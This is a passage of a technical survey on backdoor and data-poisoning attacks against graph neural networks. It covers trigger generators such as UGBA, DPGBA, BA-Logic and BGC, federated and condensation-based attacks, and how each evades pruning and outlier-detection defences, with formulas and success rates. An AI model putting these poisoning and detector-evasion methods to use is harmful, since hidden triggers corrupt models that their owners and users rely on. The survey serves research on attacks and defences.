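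### Choosing the nodes and disguising the trigger

UGBA addresses both weaknesses, the large budget and the dissimilar edges. To save on budget, the attacker chooses nodes that represent many others. He trains a GCN on the labelled data, takes each unlabelled node's vector $h_i$, and groups the vectors within each non-target class into clusters. He then scores each node by

$$m(v_i) = \|h_i - h_c\| + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i)$$

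where $h_c$ is the centre of the node's cluster and $\lambda$ sets how much its number of edges counts. A node near the centre is typical of its cluster, so a model that learns to respond to a trigger there should respond on similar nodes as well. The second term steers the attacker away from well-connected nodes, whose false labels would damage the predictions for many neighbours and might draw attention. The paper says to take the nodes with the highest scores, but both terms are penalties, so it presumably means the lowest. On OGB-arxiv, a budget of 160 allows about four nodes for each of the 39 other classes.

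A small neural network then generates a trigger for each chosen node from that node's own features. It produces both the features of the trigger nodes and the edges among them. To get past Prune, it has an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i} \sum_{(j,k) \in \mathcal{E}_i} \max\big(0,\ T - \text{sim}(j, k)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_i$ contains the edges inside node $i$'s trigger and the edge that attaches the trigger to the node. With a threshold $T$ of 0.8, an edge with similarity 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss and an edge with similarity 0.9 adds nothing. This loss therefore doesn't push the generator to raise similarity above the threshold.

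UGBA alternates between training a surrogate GCN for five steps on the poisoned data and training the trigger generator for one step to make the surrogate predict the target class for triggered nodes. UGBA treats the surrogate's weights as fixed during the generator's step, so it omits the term in GTA's gradient that measures how changing the trigger would alter what the model learns.

The next table gives results averaged over three victim architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, a graph attention network). The attacker poisons 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed (a network of medical papers in three classes), 80 in Flickr (a network of images) and 160 in OGB-arxiv.

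| | GTA | GTA, Prune | UGBA | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD | UGBA's effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | +0.8 |
| Pubmed | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% | +0.2 |
| Flickr | 88.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% | −0.3 |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.0% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% | −1.4 |

The last column compares the backdoored model's clean accuracy with that of a clean model, with no defence applied. The slight gains on Cora and Pubmed are probably noise.

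In some cases, the attack's success rate varies widely between runs. Against a GAT on Flickr with Prune, it averaged 72% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points. Trigger size matters little beyond a minimum. On OGB-arxiv, a single trigger node succeeded 83% of the time without a defence and 65% under Prune+LD. Two nodes reached 99% and 94%, and larger triggers did no better.

With pruning, the earlier attacks' success rates fall to zero on Flickr but stay at or above about 21% on Pubmed and 15% on Cora. The model probably predicts the target class about this often without a working trigger, which should happen more on datasets with few classes (Pubmed has three and Cora has seven). If so, UGBA's 92% on Pubmed includes some nodes that the model would have assigned to the target class anyway.

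UGBA's success against Prune is also less surprising when their similarity thresholds are compared. Prune deletes edges with a similarity below about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. UGBA trains its generator to aim for at least 0.5 on the first three datasets and 0.8 on the last, which would keep its edges from being deleted. A defender could raise Prune's thresholds, but this would delete more legitimate edges.

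Dai, Lin and colleagues also compared UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA, two evasion attacks that inject nodes at test time. They tested the attacks on a pruned GCN and on two architectures built to withstand attacks, RobustGCN and GNNGuard. RobustGCN represents hidden vectors as probability distributions and gives uncertain ones less weight, while GNNGuard reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbours. Against GNNGuard, UGBA succeeded on 99.9% of Flickr nodes and 96.9% of OGB-arxiv nodes, while the evasion attacks succeeded on at most 56.0% and 42.6%. Against the other two models, UGBA led by 20 to 30 percentage points.

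This direct comparison of the two kinds of attack is rare but hard to interpret. Dai, Lin and colleagues do not say whether the evasion attacks aimed for the target class or for any wrong label. If any wrong label counts, 56% on Flickr is close to a GNN's error rate without an attack, since clean accuracy there is only 46%. The backdoor attacker also had access to the training data, which the evasion attacker doesn't need.

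### Outlier detection and DPGBA

Dai, Lin and colleagues define an "unnoticeable" attack as one that poisons few nodes and keeps cosine similarity high along the trigger's edges. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the features. If a node has the features (1, 2) and its trigger has (10, 20), their similarity is 1, yet the trigger contributes ten times as much to any average as a normal neighbour would. An attacker could exploit this in the toy fraud detector from earlier, where a fraudster with nine neighbours needed three trigger neighbours because averaging diluted the odd feature. One trigger neighbour would be enough if it could set that feature to 10 instead of 1.

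Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the triggers GTA and UGBA generate on Pubmed have features far from those of real papers. They argue that a victim model learns to associate an extreme pattern with the target class more easily than an ordinary one, so a generator trained for attack success will tend to produce extreme features unless it is constrained.

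Standard tools can easily find extreme nodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder, which compresses each node's data and then reconstructs it. Because it learns mostly from ordinary nodes, it reconstructs unusual ones badly. The defender trains it on the poisoned graph, deletes the 3% of nodes with the highest reconstruction error, and trains the classifier on the rest. At test time, the defender deletes any new node whose error is above the same cut-off, so the defence also acts on triggers that the attacker attaches later.

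On Pubmed, with 40 poisoned nodes and a GCN as the victim, the defence reduced GTA's success rate from 86.6% to zero and UGBA's from 92.3% to zero. Accuracy on clean nodes hardly changed. The 40 triggers contained 120 nodes and the defence deleted about 480, so roughly 360 of the deleted nodes were real papers. The random triggers survived because their features came from real data, but they worked only about 30% of the time even without the defence.

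The attack success rates of exactly zero are odd. Under Prune+LD, GTA still succeeded 22% of the time on this dataset, which is probably about how often a three-class model predicts the target class without a working trigger. Zhang, Lin and colleagues may count every node whose trigger the detector deletes as a failed attack. That would be reasonable, but it would make the two defences look more different than they are.

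Their reply on the attacker's side is DPGBA ("distribution preserving graph backdoor attack"). It pits the trigger generator against a detector $f_d$ that learns to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones:

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

The detector, with weights $\theta_d$, is trained to output 1 for real nodes and 0 for triggers. The generator, with weights $\theta_g$, is trained to produce triggers for which the detector outputs 1. The detector takes twenty training steps for each generator step, so the generator always trains against a fairly good detector.

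The set $\mathcal{V}_s$ contains only typical nodes. Real graphs contain outliers, and if the detector learned to classify them as genuine, the generator could get past it by imitating them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore first run an autoencoder on the clean graph and leave out the nodes it reconstructs badly.

Ordinary-looking triggers have less effect on the victim, so DPGBA compensates by changing how it trains the generator. It adds a loss that pulls the surrogate model's embeddings of triggered nodes toward each other and toward those of the target class, and pushes them away from those of other classes. It also gives more weight to difficult nodes. If the surrogate gives a triggered node the target class with probability $p$, that node has weight $e^{-p}$ in the training loss, so a node at 0.1 counts about 2.2 times as much as one at 0.9.

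The attacker's knowledge is the same as in UGBA. Zhang, Lin and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed, 160 in Flickr and 565 in OGB-arxiv, choosing them at random. These are the success rates against a GCN, with and without outlier detection:

| | UGBA | UGBA, outlier detection | DPGBA | DPGBA, outlier detection | DPGBA's effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.3% | 0% | 97.7% | 94.4% | −0.3 |
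| Pubmed | 93.1% | 0% | 92.3% | 91.2% | −0.1 |
| Flickr | 96.9% | 0% | 98.8% | 96.0% | +0.2 |
| OGB-arxiv | 99.4% | 0% | 95.6% | 93.2% | −0.4 |

They also tried five other outlier detectors, and DPGBA's success rate stayed above 90% with each of them on every dataset.

It is less clear whether a single set of triggers can pass both kinds of check. For their test against Prune, Zhang, Lin and colleagues added UGBA's similarity loss to the generator, and the attack then succeeded 89% to 95% of the time. They didn't report results against pruning and outlier detection together, or for the plain version of DPGBA against Prune. An attacker who expects both defences has to satisfy both constraints, which may lower the success rate or require a larger budget.

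DPGBA measures how "unnoticeable" a trigger node is by how normal it looks to an outlier detector. This measure ignores the labels, although the attack adds 565 false labels on OGB-arxiv, more than an average class has in total. It can also miss invalid feature values. Cora's features record whether a word occurs in a paper, so they should be 0 or 1, but the generators in both attacks output arbitrary numbers, and neither paper describes rounding them. A check for impossible values might expose the triggers on Cora, as Dong and colleagues pointed out for GTA's molecules.

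### Attacks with correct labels

UGBA and DPGBA both depend on false labels. On a platform whose own staff label the accounts, an attacker may be able to add fake accounts but not change anyone's label. A clean-label attacker attaches triggers only to nodes that already belong to the target class and hopes the model will learn to associate the trigger with that class.

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, adapted the earlier attacks to this clean-label restriction. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, GTA succeeded 38.4% of the time, UGBA 71.1% and DPGBA 64.2%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed each rate by at most half a percentage point. An older clean-label attack, which attaches random subgraphs, succeeded 22% of the time, about the floor for this dataset.

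As in the toy fraud detector, training on a correctly labelled account does little to increase the trigger's weight $w$. False labels work well because the ordinary features predict a different label, and the model can fit the false one only by using the trigger.

Zhang, Ma and Dai confirmed this with GNNExplainer, the tool that Xu and colleagues used to place their triggers. For each poisoned node in Cora, they identified the three nearby nodes that were most important to the prediction. Trigger nodes made up 21% of these for GTA, 42% for UGBA and 34% for DPGBA, so ordinary neighbours mostly determined the prediction. Attacks with higher percentages also had higher success rates.

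They also offer a theorem that connects the two. If $\gamma$ is the trigger's share of the important nodes, a node $i$ with $\deg_i$ neighbours receives the target class with probability at most

$$2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i\, (1-\gamma)^2\, \|\mu_t - \mu_i\|^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest value a feature can take, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_i$ are the average features of the target class and the node's own class. The bound rises with $\gamma$, as the explanation predicts.

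The theorem provides almost no numerical guarantee. Pubmed has 500 features and an average of 4.5 neighbours per node. If the two classes' averages differ by a tenth of $S$ in every feature and the trigger has no importance, the formula gives an upper limit of about 978 for a probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. The published proof also has a gap. Its last step needs a lower bound on $\|W(\mu_t - \mu_i)\|$, but it uses the product of the norms of $W$ and $\mu_t - \mu_i$, which can be larger. The measurements are better evidence for the explanation than the theorem is.

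Their own attack, BA-Logic, makes two changes. The first is to poison target-class nodes that a clean model finds hard to classify. If $p(y_t \mid v)$ is the probability that a clean GCN gives the correct class, the score is

$$U(v) = \big(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\big) - \sum_{j} p(y_j \mid v) \log p(y_j \mid v)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model is undecided between all classes. A node with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores about 0.49, and one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores about 1.69. The attacker chooses nodes like the second because their ordinary features don't fully predict the label, so the model can learn to use the trigger as well. In the toy detector, such a node would be a legitimate account with a weak $x$ of 0.4 and a score of −0.2. Training has to correct that score, and can do so by raising $w$.

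The second change acts on the generator. BA-Logic defines a node's importance as the size of the gradient of the target-class score with respect to that node's features, written $S_v$ below. It then adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_i \max\Big(0,\ T - \Big(\sum_{v \in g_i} S_v - \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(i)} S_v\Big)\Big)$$

which is zero once the trigger nodes in $g_i$ are together more important than the clean nodes around node $i$ by a margin $T$. Without a margin, the generator could keep increasing the gradients forever and ruin the model. A further loss keeps cosine similarity high, as in UGBA.

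The attacker again knows the training data, or part of it, and relies on a surrogate GCN. Against a GCN victim, the success rates were:

| | Poisoned nodes | UGBA, clean-label | DPGBA, clean-label | BA-Logic | BA-Logic's loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100 | 68.3% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 0.2 |
| Pubmed | 100 | 71.2% | 64.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 |
| Flickr | 200 | 66.5% | 69.7% | 100% | 0.2 |
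| OGB-arxiv | 200 | 69.7% | 59.0% | 98.0% | 0.8 |

Node selection alone doesn't account for the improvement. When Zhang, Ma and Dai gave the older attacks the same choice of nodes, none averaged more than 72% on any dataset.

The budget of 100 poisoned papers is very large for Cora. The dataset's seven classes average 387 papers each, and half of all papers are held out for testing, so 100 is about half of what an average class has left for training. Smaller budgets give a better idea of the threat. With 10 poisoned nodes the attack succeeded 65% of the time on Cora and 62% on Pubmed, with 20 it reached 87% and 88%, and with 50 it reached 96% on both. UGBA had achieved 97% on Cora with 10 false labels, so an attacker who gives up control of the labels needs more poisoned nodes to succeed as often.

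Like the other two papers, this one doesn't report how often a clean model assigns the triggered nodes to the target class, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the success is evasion. But a trigger that only fooled clean models would work equally well at any budget. The rise from 62% to 96% on Pubmed therefore suggests that at least a third of the final success depends on poisoning, although the attack also retrains the generator for each budget. Much of the 62% could be evasion.

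BA-Logic works on very large graphs and on graphs without homophily, where connected nodes often have different labels. It succeeded 87% of the time on a network of 2.4 million products, and at least 98% of the time on Squirrel and Chameleon, which lack homophily. The second result makes sense because the attack gives the trigger more influence than the neighbours, whatever their labels.

Zhang, Ma and Dai tested the attack against more recent defences than were available for the earlier papers. On OGB-arxiv, it succeeded 96.8% of the time against Prune, 97.0% against RobustGCN and 95.4% against GNNGuard. It also reached 93.2% against RIGBD, a 2025 defence that deletes edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change. A clean-label node can keep its correct prediction after losing its trigger, so RIGBD has few changes to detect. RIGBD did, however, reduce the success rates of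 the clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA to below 1%.

They then designed four defences specifically against BA-Logic, all of which discourage the model from relying too heavily on a few nodes. On OGB-arxiv, the attack still succeeded 80% to 92% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to between 60% and 62%, compared with about 66% for a defended but unattacked model. On Cora, accuracy under both attack and defence was between 70% and 76%, down from 84%. A model's owner might well notice such a drop, even if the backdoor survived.

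The list of tested defences doesn't include an outlier detector. BA-Logic uses cosine similarity to measure how unnoticeable its triggers are, as UGBA does, and outlier detection removed all of UGBA's triggers. BA-Logic's extra loss also pushes the generator to make triggers influential, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues blame that pressure for extreme features. Its triggers may be just as easy to find, so its results against other defences don't show that it evades every known check.

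### Triggers made of features

An attacker can also change only node features and leave every edge in place. Xu and colleagues proposed such an attack for node classification in the same 2021 paper that tested random subgraphs on molecules. According to Zhang, Ma and Dai, the attacker uses GraphLIME to estimate which features matter most for a prediction, then overwrites those features with the trigger's values. They also list CGBA, by Xing and colleagues (2024), which changes representative features without changing the labels.

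A trigger that only changes the features of existing nodes adds no nodes for an outlier detector to delete and no edges for Prune to cut. Both defences can still detect it, because the new features can make a node an outlier or dissimilar to its real neighbours. The number of added nodes and edges is therefore a poor measure of how noticeable the attack is.

In some architectures, a trigger in a node's own features also has less influence than one in an injected neighbour. In one round of a GCN, the features of an account with ten neighbours count for 1/11 of its own new vector, or about 0.09. A fake account linked only to that account would count for $1/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.20, because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. The fake account would therefore have more than twice the influence, even before the attacker exaggerates its features.

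Whether feature triggers are practical depends on whose features the attacker needs to change. Zhang, Ma and Dai argue that registering fake accounts is easier than editing the profiles of existing users. That is true of strangers' profiles, which the attacker may need to edit for poisoning, but a fraudster can edit his own profile at test time. An attacker who owns some long-standing, correctly labelled accounts could edit them both to poison the training data and to trigger the backdoor, without adding fake neighbours.

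Published comparisons give little evidence of how well this works. Zhang, Ma and Dai used Xu and colleagues' method as a baseline and report success rates of 27% to 32% in their main comparison. They ran it with a random subgraph as its trigger, so those figures don't apply to the feature version.

### Several target classes at once

All of these attacks have one target class, but an attacker might want several, for example to make one account look like an ordinary customer and another like a merchant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attack by Yourself* that the usual generators perform poorly as the number of target classes grows, because they are small networks that contain no information about what distinguishes one class from another.

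EUMC, an attack by Li, Liu and colleagues, replaces the generator with a pool of subgraphs taken from the attacked graph itself. They measure how attaching each subgraph shifts the predicted class probabilities, and use the shifts to assign it a target class. To attack a node, the attacker selects a suitable subgraph for the target class and attaches it to the node. They report that this works on several real datasets and GNN architectures, including models with defences.

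Copying real subgraphs to use as triggers is a simple way to counter outlier detection, since every trigger node has features that occur in the data. But the edge attaching the subgraph is new and may join dissimilar nodes, which is presumably why the attack selects a trigger to suit each target. Copying also leaves duplicate subgraphs that a defender could search for.

Matching subgraphs to classes makes the clean-model comparison especially important. A subgraph that shifts predictions towards a class before any poisoning is already a mild evasion attack, much like the anchor nodes that Zang and colleagues found. Poisoning then strengthens an association that the model partly has. This should reduce the number of poisoned nodes needed for each class, which matters when the attacker has several target classes. In UGBA's experiments on OGB-arxiv, 160 poisoned nodes were enough for one class,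 but splitting them across all 40 classes would leave four for each.

In graph classification, Khan and colleagues' BadImplant attaches triggers as new nodes so that one model can contain several triggers, each with its own target class. Attacks on node classification already attach triggers this way, but triggers on nearby nodes can still interfere with one another because, in a two-layer model, each trigger also influences the neighbours of the node it is attached to.

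## Other routes into training

Many organisations train models jointly with partners, buy processed data or reuse a model that someone else trained. Each of these arrangements gives an outsider some influence over training.

### A dishonest partner in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations (the clients) train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current weights, each client trains on its own data, and the server averages the returned weights. Nobody else sees or checks a client's data, so a dishonest client can attach triggers and change labels.

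The toy fraud detector from earlier shows how one client can backdoor the shared model. Suppose five banks of equal size train it together, and one poisons its data so that its local training always ends at $w = 6$. The other four see only accounts with $r = 0$, so they return whatever $w$ they received. In the first round the server averages one 6 and four 0s and gets 1.2. In the second it averages one 6 and four 1.2s and gets 2.16. After $t$ rounds,

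$$w = 6\,(1 - 0.8^t)$$

which passes 4 in the fifth round. From then on, a fraudster with two ordinary neighbours and one trigger neighbour gets approved. If the dishonest bank then leaves, $w$ stays where it is, because the clean data never moves it.

In a real GNN, clean data can weaken the backdoor. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for graph classification in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*. Their attack, Opt-GDBA, adapts the trigger to each graph. With eight of 40 clients malicious, the backdoored models assigned between 86% and 99% of triggered graphs to the target class, compared with 40% to 63% for random triggers spread over the malicious clients.

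Training then continued for 200 rounds on clean data. Triggers of three or four nodes lost at most eight percentage points. Oddly, five-node triggers planted by 30% of the clients fell much further, to between 60% and 77%, even though they were larger and more attackers had planted them. Perhaps a larger subgraph has more in common with ordinary graphs, so clean training changes more of the weights that respond to it.

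Eight malicious clients among 40 is a lot. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 13 datasets and 1,725 configurations, used five clients and by default made only one malicious. That client poisons a tenth of its own data, or about 2% of the total if all clients hold the same amount. The benchmark reports separate attack success rates for the malicious client and the honest ones. Its results first appeared in a 2023 preprint of the same name.

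Attacks succeeded much more often on the malicious client than on honest clients. When a GCN classified nodes, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the malicious client, but the reported rate for honest clients was 24.5%. In graph classification, the best attack reached 82.2% on the malicious client and 61.9% on honest clients. An attacker who wants to fool the other banks needs the attack to work on honest clients. Without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the backdoor caused any of the 24.5%.

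Tailored triggers weren't always better. For graph classification, GTA's triggers succeeded 13.9% of the time when placed at random positions, while a small-world subgraph placed according to how clustered the nodes were succeeded 82.2% of the time. That fits GTA's poor results elsewhere when the attacker controls only the data. For node classification, adaptive triggers did better on most models.

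Adding malicious clients raised the attack's success rate for node classification with a GCN or a graph attention network but lowered it with GraphSAGE. Liu, Lai and colleagues list as a takeaway that more malicious clients and more poisoned data make the attack stronger, but their results are more mixed. In node classification, for example, poisoning more data slightly lowered the success rate.

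### Partners with different data about the same people

In vertical federated learning, all participants have the same nodes, but each holds different features and edges for them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of credit scoring in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*. A lender has transaction records and the credit labels, a social media company has the friendships, and an online shop has purchasing behaviour. Each runs a GNN on its own data and sends the resulting vectors to the lender. The lender combines them into a prediction, compares it with the label, and sends gradients back so the others can update their models.

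The attacker is a participant without labels, such as the shop. He can't change a label, and he can't add fake customers because everyone works from the same list of nodes. He does know a few people who belong to the target class, four in the main experiments. The attack, BVG, writes its trigger into the features he already holds, both for the node he is attacking and for nodes a few steps away. He improves the trigger $\delta$ with the gradients from the lender:

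$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(F(a(G_p, \delta_t)), y_t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $G_p$ is the neighbourhood of one of the four known nodes, $F$ is the whole federated model and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step moves every feature of the trigger a little in the direction that makes the target class $y_t$ more likely, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ then trims any change larger than $\epsilon$. Meanwhile the model trains on the four nodes with the trigger attached and their correct labels kept.

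With so few examples, a backdoor can work in one round and fail in the next. The attacker can't see the model's predictions, so he checks whether his own GNN produces similar vectors for all the nodes with triggers. If the vectors aren't similar enough, he reverts to the previous round's local model and trigger.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this on Cora, Cora ML (a related citation network) and Pubmed, with two participants who each held half of the features and half of the edges. Across three architectures, BVG succeeded 99.1% to 100% of the time, compared with 87.0% to 99.3% for VILLAIN, an earlier attack on vertical learning that they adapted to graphs. With three or four participants, BVG's success rate fell slightly, perhaps because the attacker then holds a smaller share of the data.

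BVG's attacker uses only four correctly labelled nodes, while BA-Logic, the clean-label attack described earlier, succeeded just 65% of the time on Cora with ten. But BVG's attacker also holds half the features of every node in the graph, runs part of the model and receives gradients from the real model throughout training.

Much of BVG's success may also come from evasion. A perturbation designed to push any node towards one class is a universal evasion attack, whether or not the model has trained on it, and training on four examples may not change the model much. The comparisons include an evasion attack adapted from earlier work on vertical learning, which succeeded 16% to 51% of the time. That attack had to work through a surrogate, so its results are weak evidence of what BVG's attacker could do without poisoning. Yang, Chen and colleagues don't report how BVG's finished trigger affects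 a model trained without it.

An attacker in this setting may not need a backdoor. The lender needs vectors from the shop for every new prediction, so a dishonest shop can alter part of the input at test time for as long as the partnership lasts. The shop can use the gradients it receives during training to make those changes effective.

### A small graph in place of a large one

Graph condensation replaces a large training graph with a much smaller synthetic one, so that a GNN trained on the small graph performs about as well as one trained on the original. A common method is gradient matching. It adjusts the features and edges of the small graph $\mathcal{S}$ until training on it would change a model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the full graph $\mathcal{G}$:

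$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\ D\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathcal{S})),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathcal{G}))\big)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two gradients. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Graph Condensation*, consider a dishonest company that offers this as a service. It has the full dataset but doesn't know which GNN the customer will train.

The company could attach triggers directly to the small graph, but that damages the customer's model and is easy to notice. Reddit's 153,932 training nodes shrink to 154, so even a handful of triggers would make up a good part of the graph. BGC, the attack by Wu and colleagues, poisons the large graph instead:

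1. The attacker picks nodes that are typical of their class, using the same score as UGBA, and labels them with the target class.
2. He trains a surrogate for a few steps on the current version of the small graph.
3. He updates a trigger generator so that the surrogate assigns triggered nodes to the target class.
4. He attaches the new triggers to the nodes he picked, and adjusts the small graph to match the gradients from this poisoned large graph.

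The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the condensation is finished, then releases only the small graph. This graph need not contain a copy of any trigger, as long as training on it changes a model's weights the way the triggers in the large graph would have.

The attack updates its trigger repeatedly because a trigger that suits the small graph early in condensation may no longer work once that graph has changed. When Wu and colleagues poisoned the large graph with GTA and then condensed it, the attack succeeded in some cases, but with one condensation method its success rate stayed below 89%.

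This table shows results for one condensation method (GCond), with a GCN as the customer's model. On Reddit, the attacker poisoned 180 nodes, about 0.1% of the training set.

| | Clean model, accuracy | Backdoored model, accuracy | Clean model, triggered nodes assigned to target | Backdoored model, triggered nodes assigned to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.3% | 80.7% | 13.4% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 71.4% | 71.6% | 16.7% | 100% |
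| Flickr | 46.9% | 46.8% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Reddit | 89.2% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 100% |

The papers on UGBA, DPGBA and BA-Logic do not include the comparison in the fourth column. It indicates that the triggers do very little to a clean model, so evasion explains almost none of BGC's success. Even the 13% on Cora and 17% on Citeseer are probably not evasion, because they are close to one divided by the number of classes (seven and six). That is about what one would expect if the triggers did nothing and the count included nodes already in the target class.

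The attack also reached at least 88% on five other architectures, but one of those results is hard to believe. Wu and colleagues report success rates of 95% to 100% against a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a node's own features. BGC's trigger consists of new neighbours, so attaching it should not change an MLP's output. Either their MLP receives some information about neighbours or their measurement doesn't match the attack they describe. Until someone explains this, there is reason for some caution about the other success rates too.

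On Citeseer, clean accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for the MLP and by 24 for APPNP, a GNN architecture. A customer who tested several architectures on clean data would notice these drops and might reject the graph, but one who trained only a GCN would see nothing wrong.

It would also be hard to find the attack by inspecting the 154 nodes. All of them are synthetic, so there are no ordinary nodes among them to compare with a suspicious one. The customer could have another company condense the same data and compare the two models' predictions, but he wouldn't know which triggers to test, and the predictions would match on almost all other inputs.

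### One encoder for many tasks

In GTA, the victim downloads a pre-trained GNN and fine-tunes it, which may weaken the backdoor. In graph prompt learning, the user freezes the pre-trained GNN (the encoder) and trains only a small classifier and a "prompt" that extends the input, such as a vector added to the node features or a small subgraph linked to the nodes. The same encoder can then serve many tasks. Graph foundation models extend this idea to encoders meant for a wide range of graphs.

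Freezing the encoder saves labelled data and computing time, but it also preserves any backdoor in the encoder's weights. The attacker can control which region of the encoder's vector space triggered nodes map to, but each user's classifier, which he hasn't seen, determines the label for that region. An encoder used for ten tasks could therefore have a backdoor that is useful to the attacker in two of them and harmless in the rest.

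*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes two earlier attacks on prompt learning. CrossBA (2024) alters the encoder and the trigger together so that triggered nodes get vectors similar to the target's and unlike those of clean nodes. Trojan Graph Prompt Attack (2024) leaves the encoder unchanged and poisons the prompt, optimising the trigger together with the task's classifier so that the backdoor resists fine-tuning. Comparing the encoder's weights with the original would expose CrossBA but not an attack through the prompt.

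A prompt in the form of a subgraph looks much like a trigger. Both are small sets of nodes with optimised features, and both change a prediction when someone links them to the input. A defender who uses such prompts can't treat every unexplained subgraph as an attack, because the defender's own system adds similar subgraphs.

Liu and Li's attack, CP-GBA, needs no access to the encoder. The attacker poisons a public graph without knowing whether the victim will use ordinary supervised training, prompt learning or contrastive learning, which trains a model without labels by giving similar vectors to altered versions of the same node. Earlier triggers transfer badly between these training methods. Liu and Li tested three earlier attacks, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, with triggers designed on Pubmed using a GCN as the surrogate. The attacks succeeded 88% to 93% of the time against a supervised graph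 attention network, but only 20% to 38% of the time against GraphPrompt, a prompt-learning method.

CP-GBA starts from real subgraphs around target-class nodes, groups similar ones and keeps a representative of each group. For each node he wants to poison, the attacker picks the subgraph whose vectors are most similar to the node's own. He then alternates between training a prompt and a classifier on a frozen encoder and adjusting the subgraphs so that nodes carrying them get the target class. The idea is that a trigger which works through a general-purpose encoder will also work on models trained in other ways. These are the success rates, averaged over the three training methods and several architectures:

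| | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% | 63% | 44% | 96% |
| Pubmed | 68% | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Facebook | 41% | 65% | 48% | 94% |
| OGB-arxiv | 24% | 70% | 73% | 92% |

Prompt learning accounts for only part of the gain. When Liu and Li optimised the same kind of subgraphs with an ordinary supervised GCN, the attack still reached 84% on Cora and 79% on OGB-arxiv, well above UGBA. Much of the gain seems to come from starting with real target-class subgraphs. This starting point may also make the triggers effective against clean models, as with the anchor nodes. The comparison that Wu and colleagues made for condensation would be useful here.

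The paper also offers a theorem meant to explain the transfer. It states that for any input, there is a modified graph for which a frozen encoder outputs exactly the vector a task requires. The proof shows only that a suitable GNN could produce such vectors, not that a particular frozen encoder does or that attaching five nodes is enough.

The prompt-learning models attacked in these tests are also weak. Without any attack, GraphPrompt is 43% accurate on Pubmed, a three-class task where random guessing would get 33%. High attack success rates against such a model are limited evidence of how the attacks would perform against one accurate enough to use.

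### When the model is itself a security tool

Attackers can use backdoors to get malicious things past a detector, such as Android malware or a hardware Trojan. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that stays inactive until a rare condition activates it. Chip designers often include circuit blocks from other companies, and a GNN can check those blocks for Trojans by treating logic gates as nodes and wires as edges.

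If developers train the detector on circuits from outsiders, a dishonest supplier can submit infected circuits that carry a trigger and a "clean" label. He then puts the same trigger into the infected circuit block he sells, hoping the detector will label it clean. If the training set is small, a few submissions could be a substantial share of it.

He can't use a random subgraph, because rewiring gates at random would break the circuit. But he can add gates that cancel out. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so two in a row return the original signal:

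$$\text{NOT}(\text{NOT}(a)) = a$$

Inserting such a pair into a wire adds two nodes to the graph and leaves the circuit's function unchanged. A particular arrangement of these pairs could serve as a trigger. GTA's Android test suggests that limiting the attacker to changes that preserve function need not make an attack much less effective.

However, the defender can easily simplify the circuit before running the detector. Chip design software routinely removes redundant gates, so it would delete the inverter pairs. The attacker would then need a trigger that preserves the circuit's function and survives simplification, which is much harder to design. Molecules and social networks have no equivalent step, because simplifying them loses information.

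### What the scenarios leave out

Most of these papers open with a plausible scenario for how an attacker gains access to training, but their experiments often assume the attacker can do more than that scenario allows.

| Scenario | What it gives the attacker | What the attack also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced graphs (Zhang and colleagues) | Training graphs and labels of his choice | Freedom to rewire the graphs he later wants misclassified |
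| User reports as labels (Dai, Lin and colleagues) | False labels of one kind | The training graph, and false labels for whichever class he targets |
| Fake accounts on a public network (Liu and Li) | New nodes and links | Part of the training data, and control of labels |
| Partner in credit scoring (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | His own features and local model | A few known target-class people, and a large share of the features |
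| Condensation service (Wu and colleagues) | The whole dataset and its labels | Customers |

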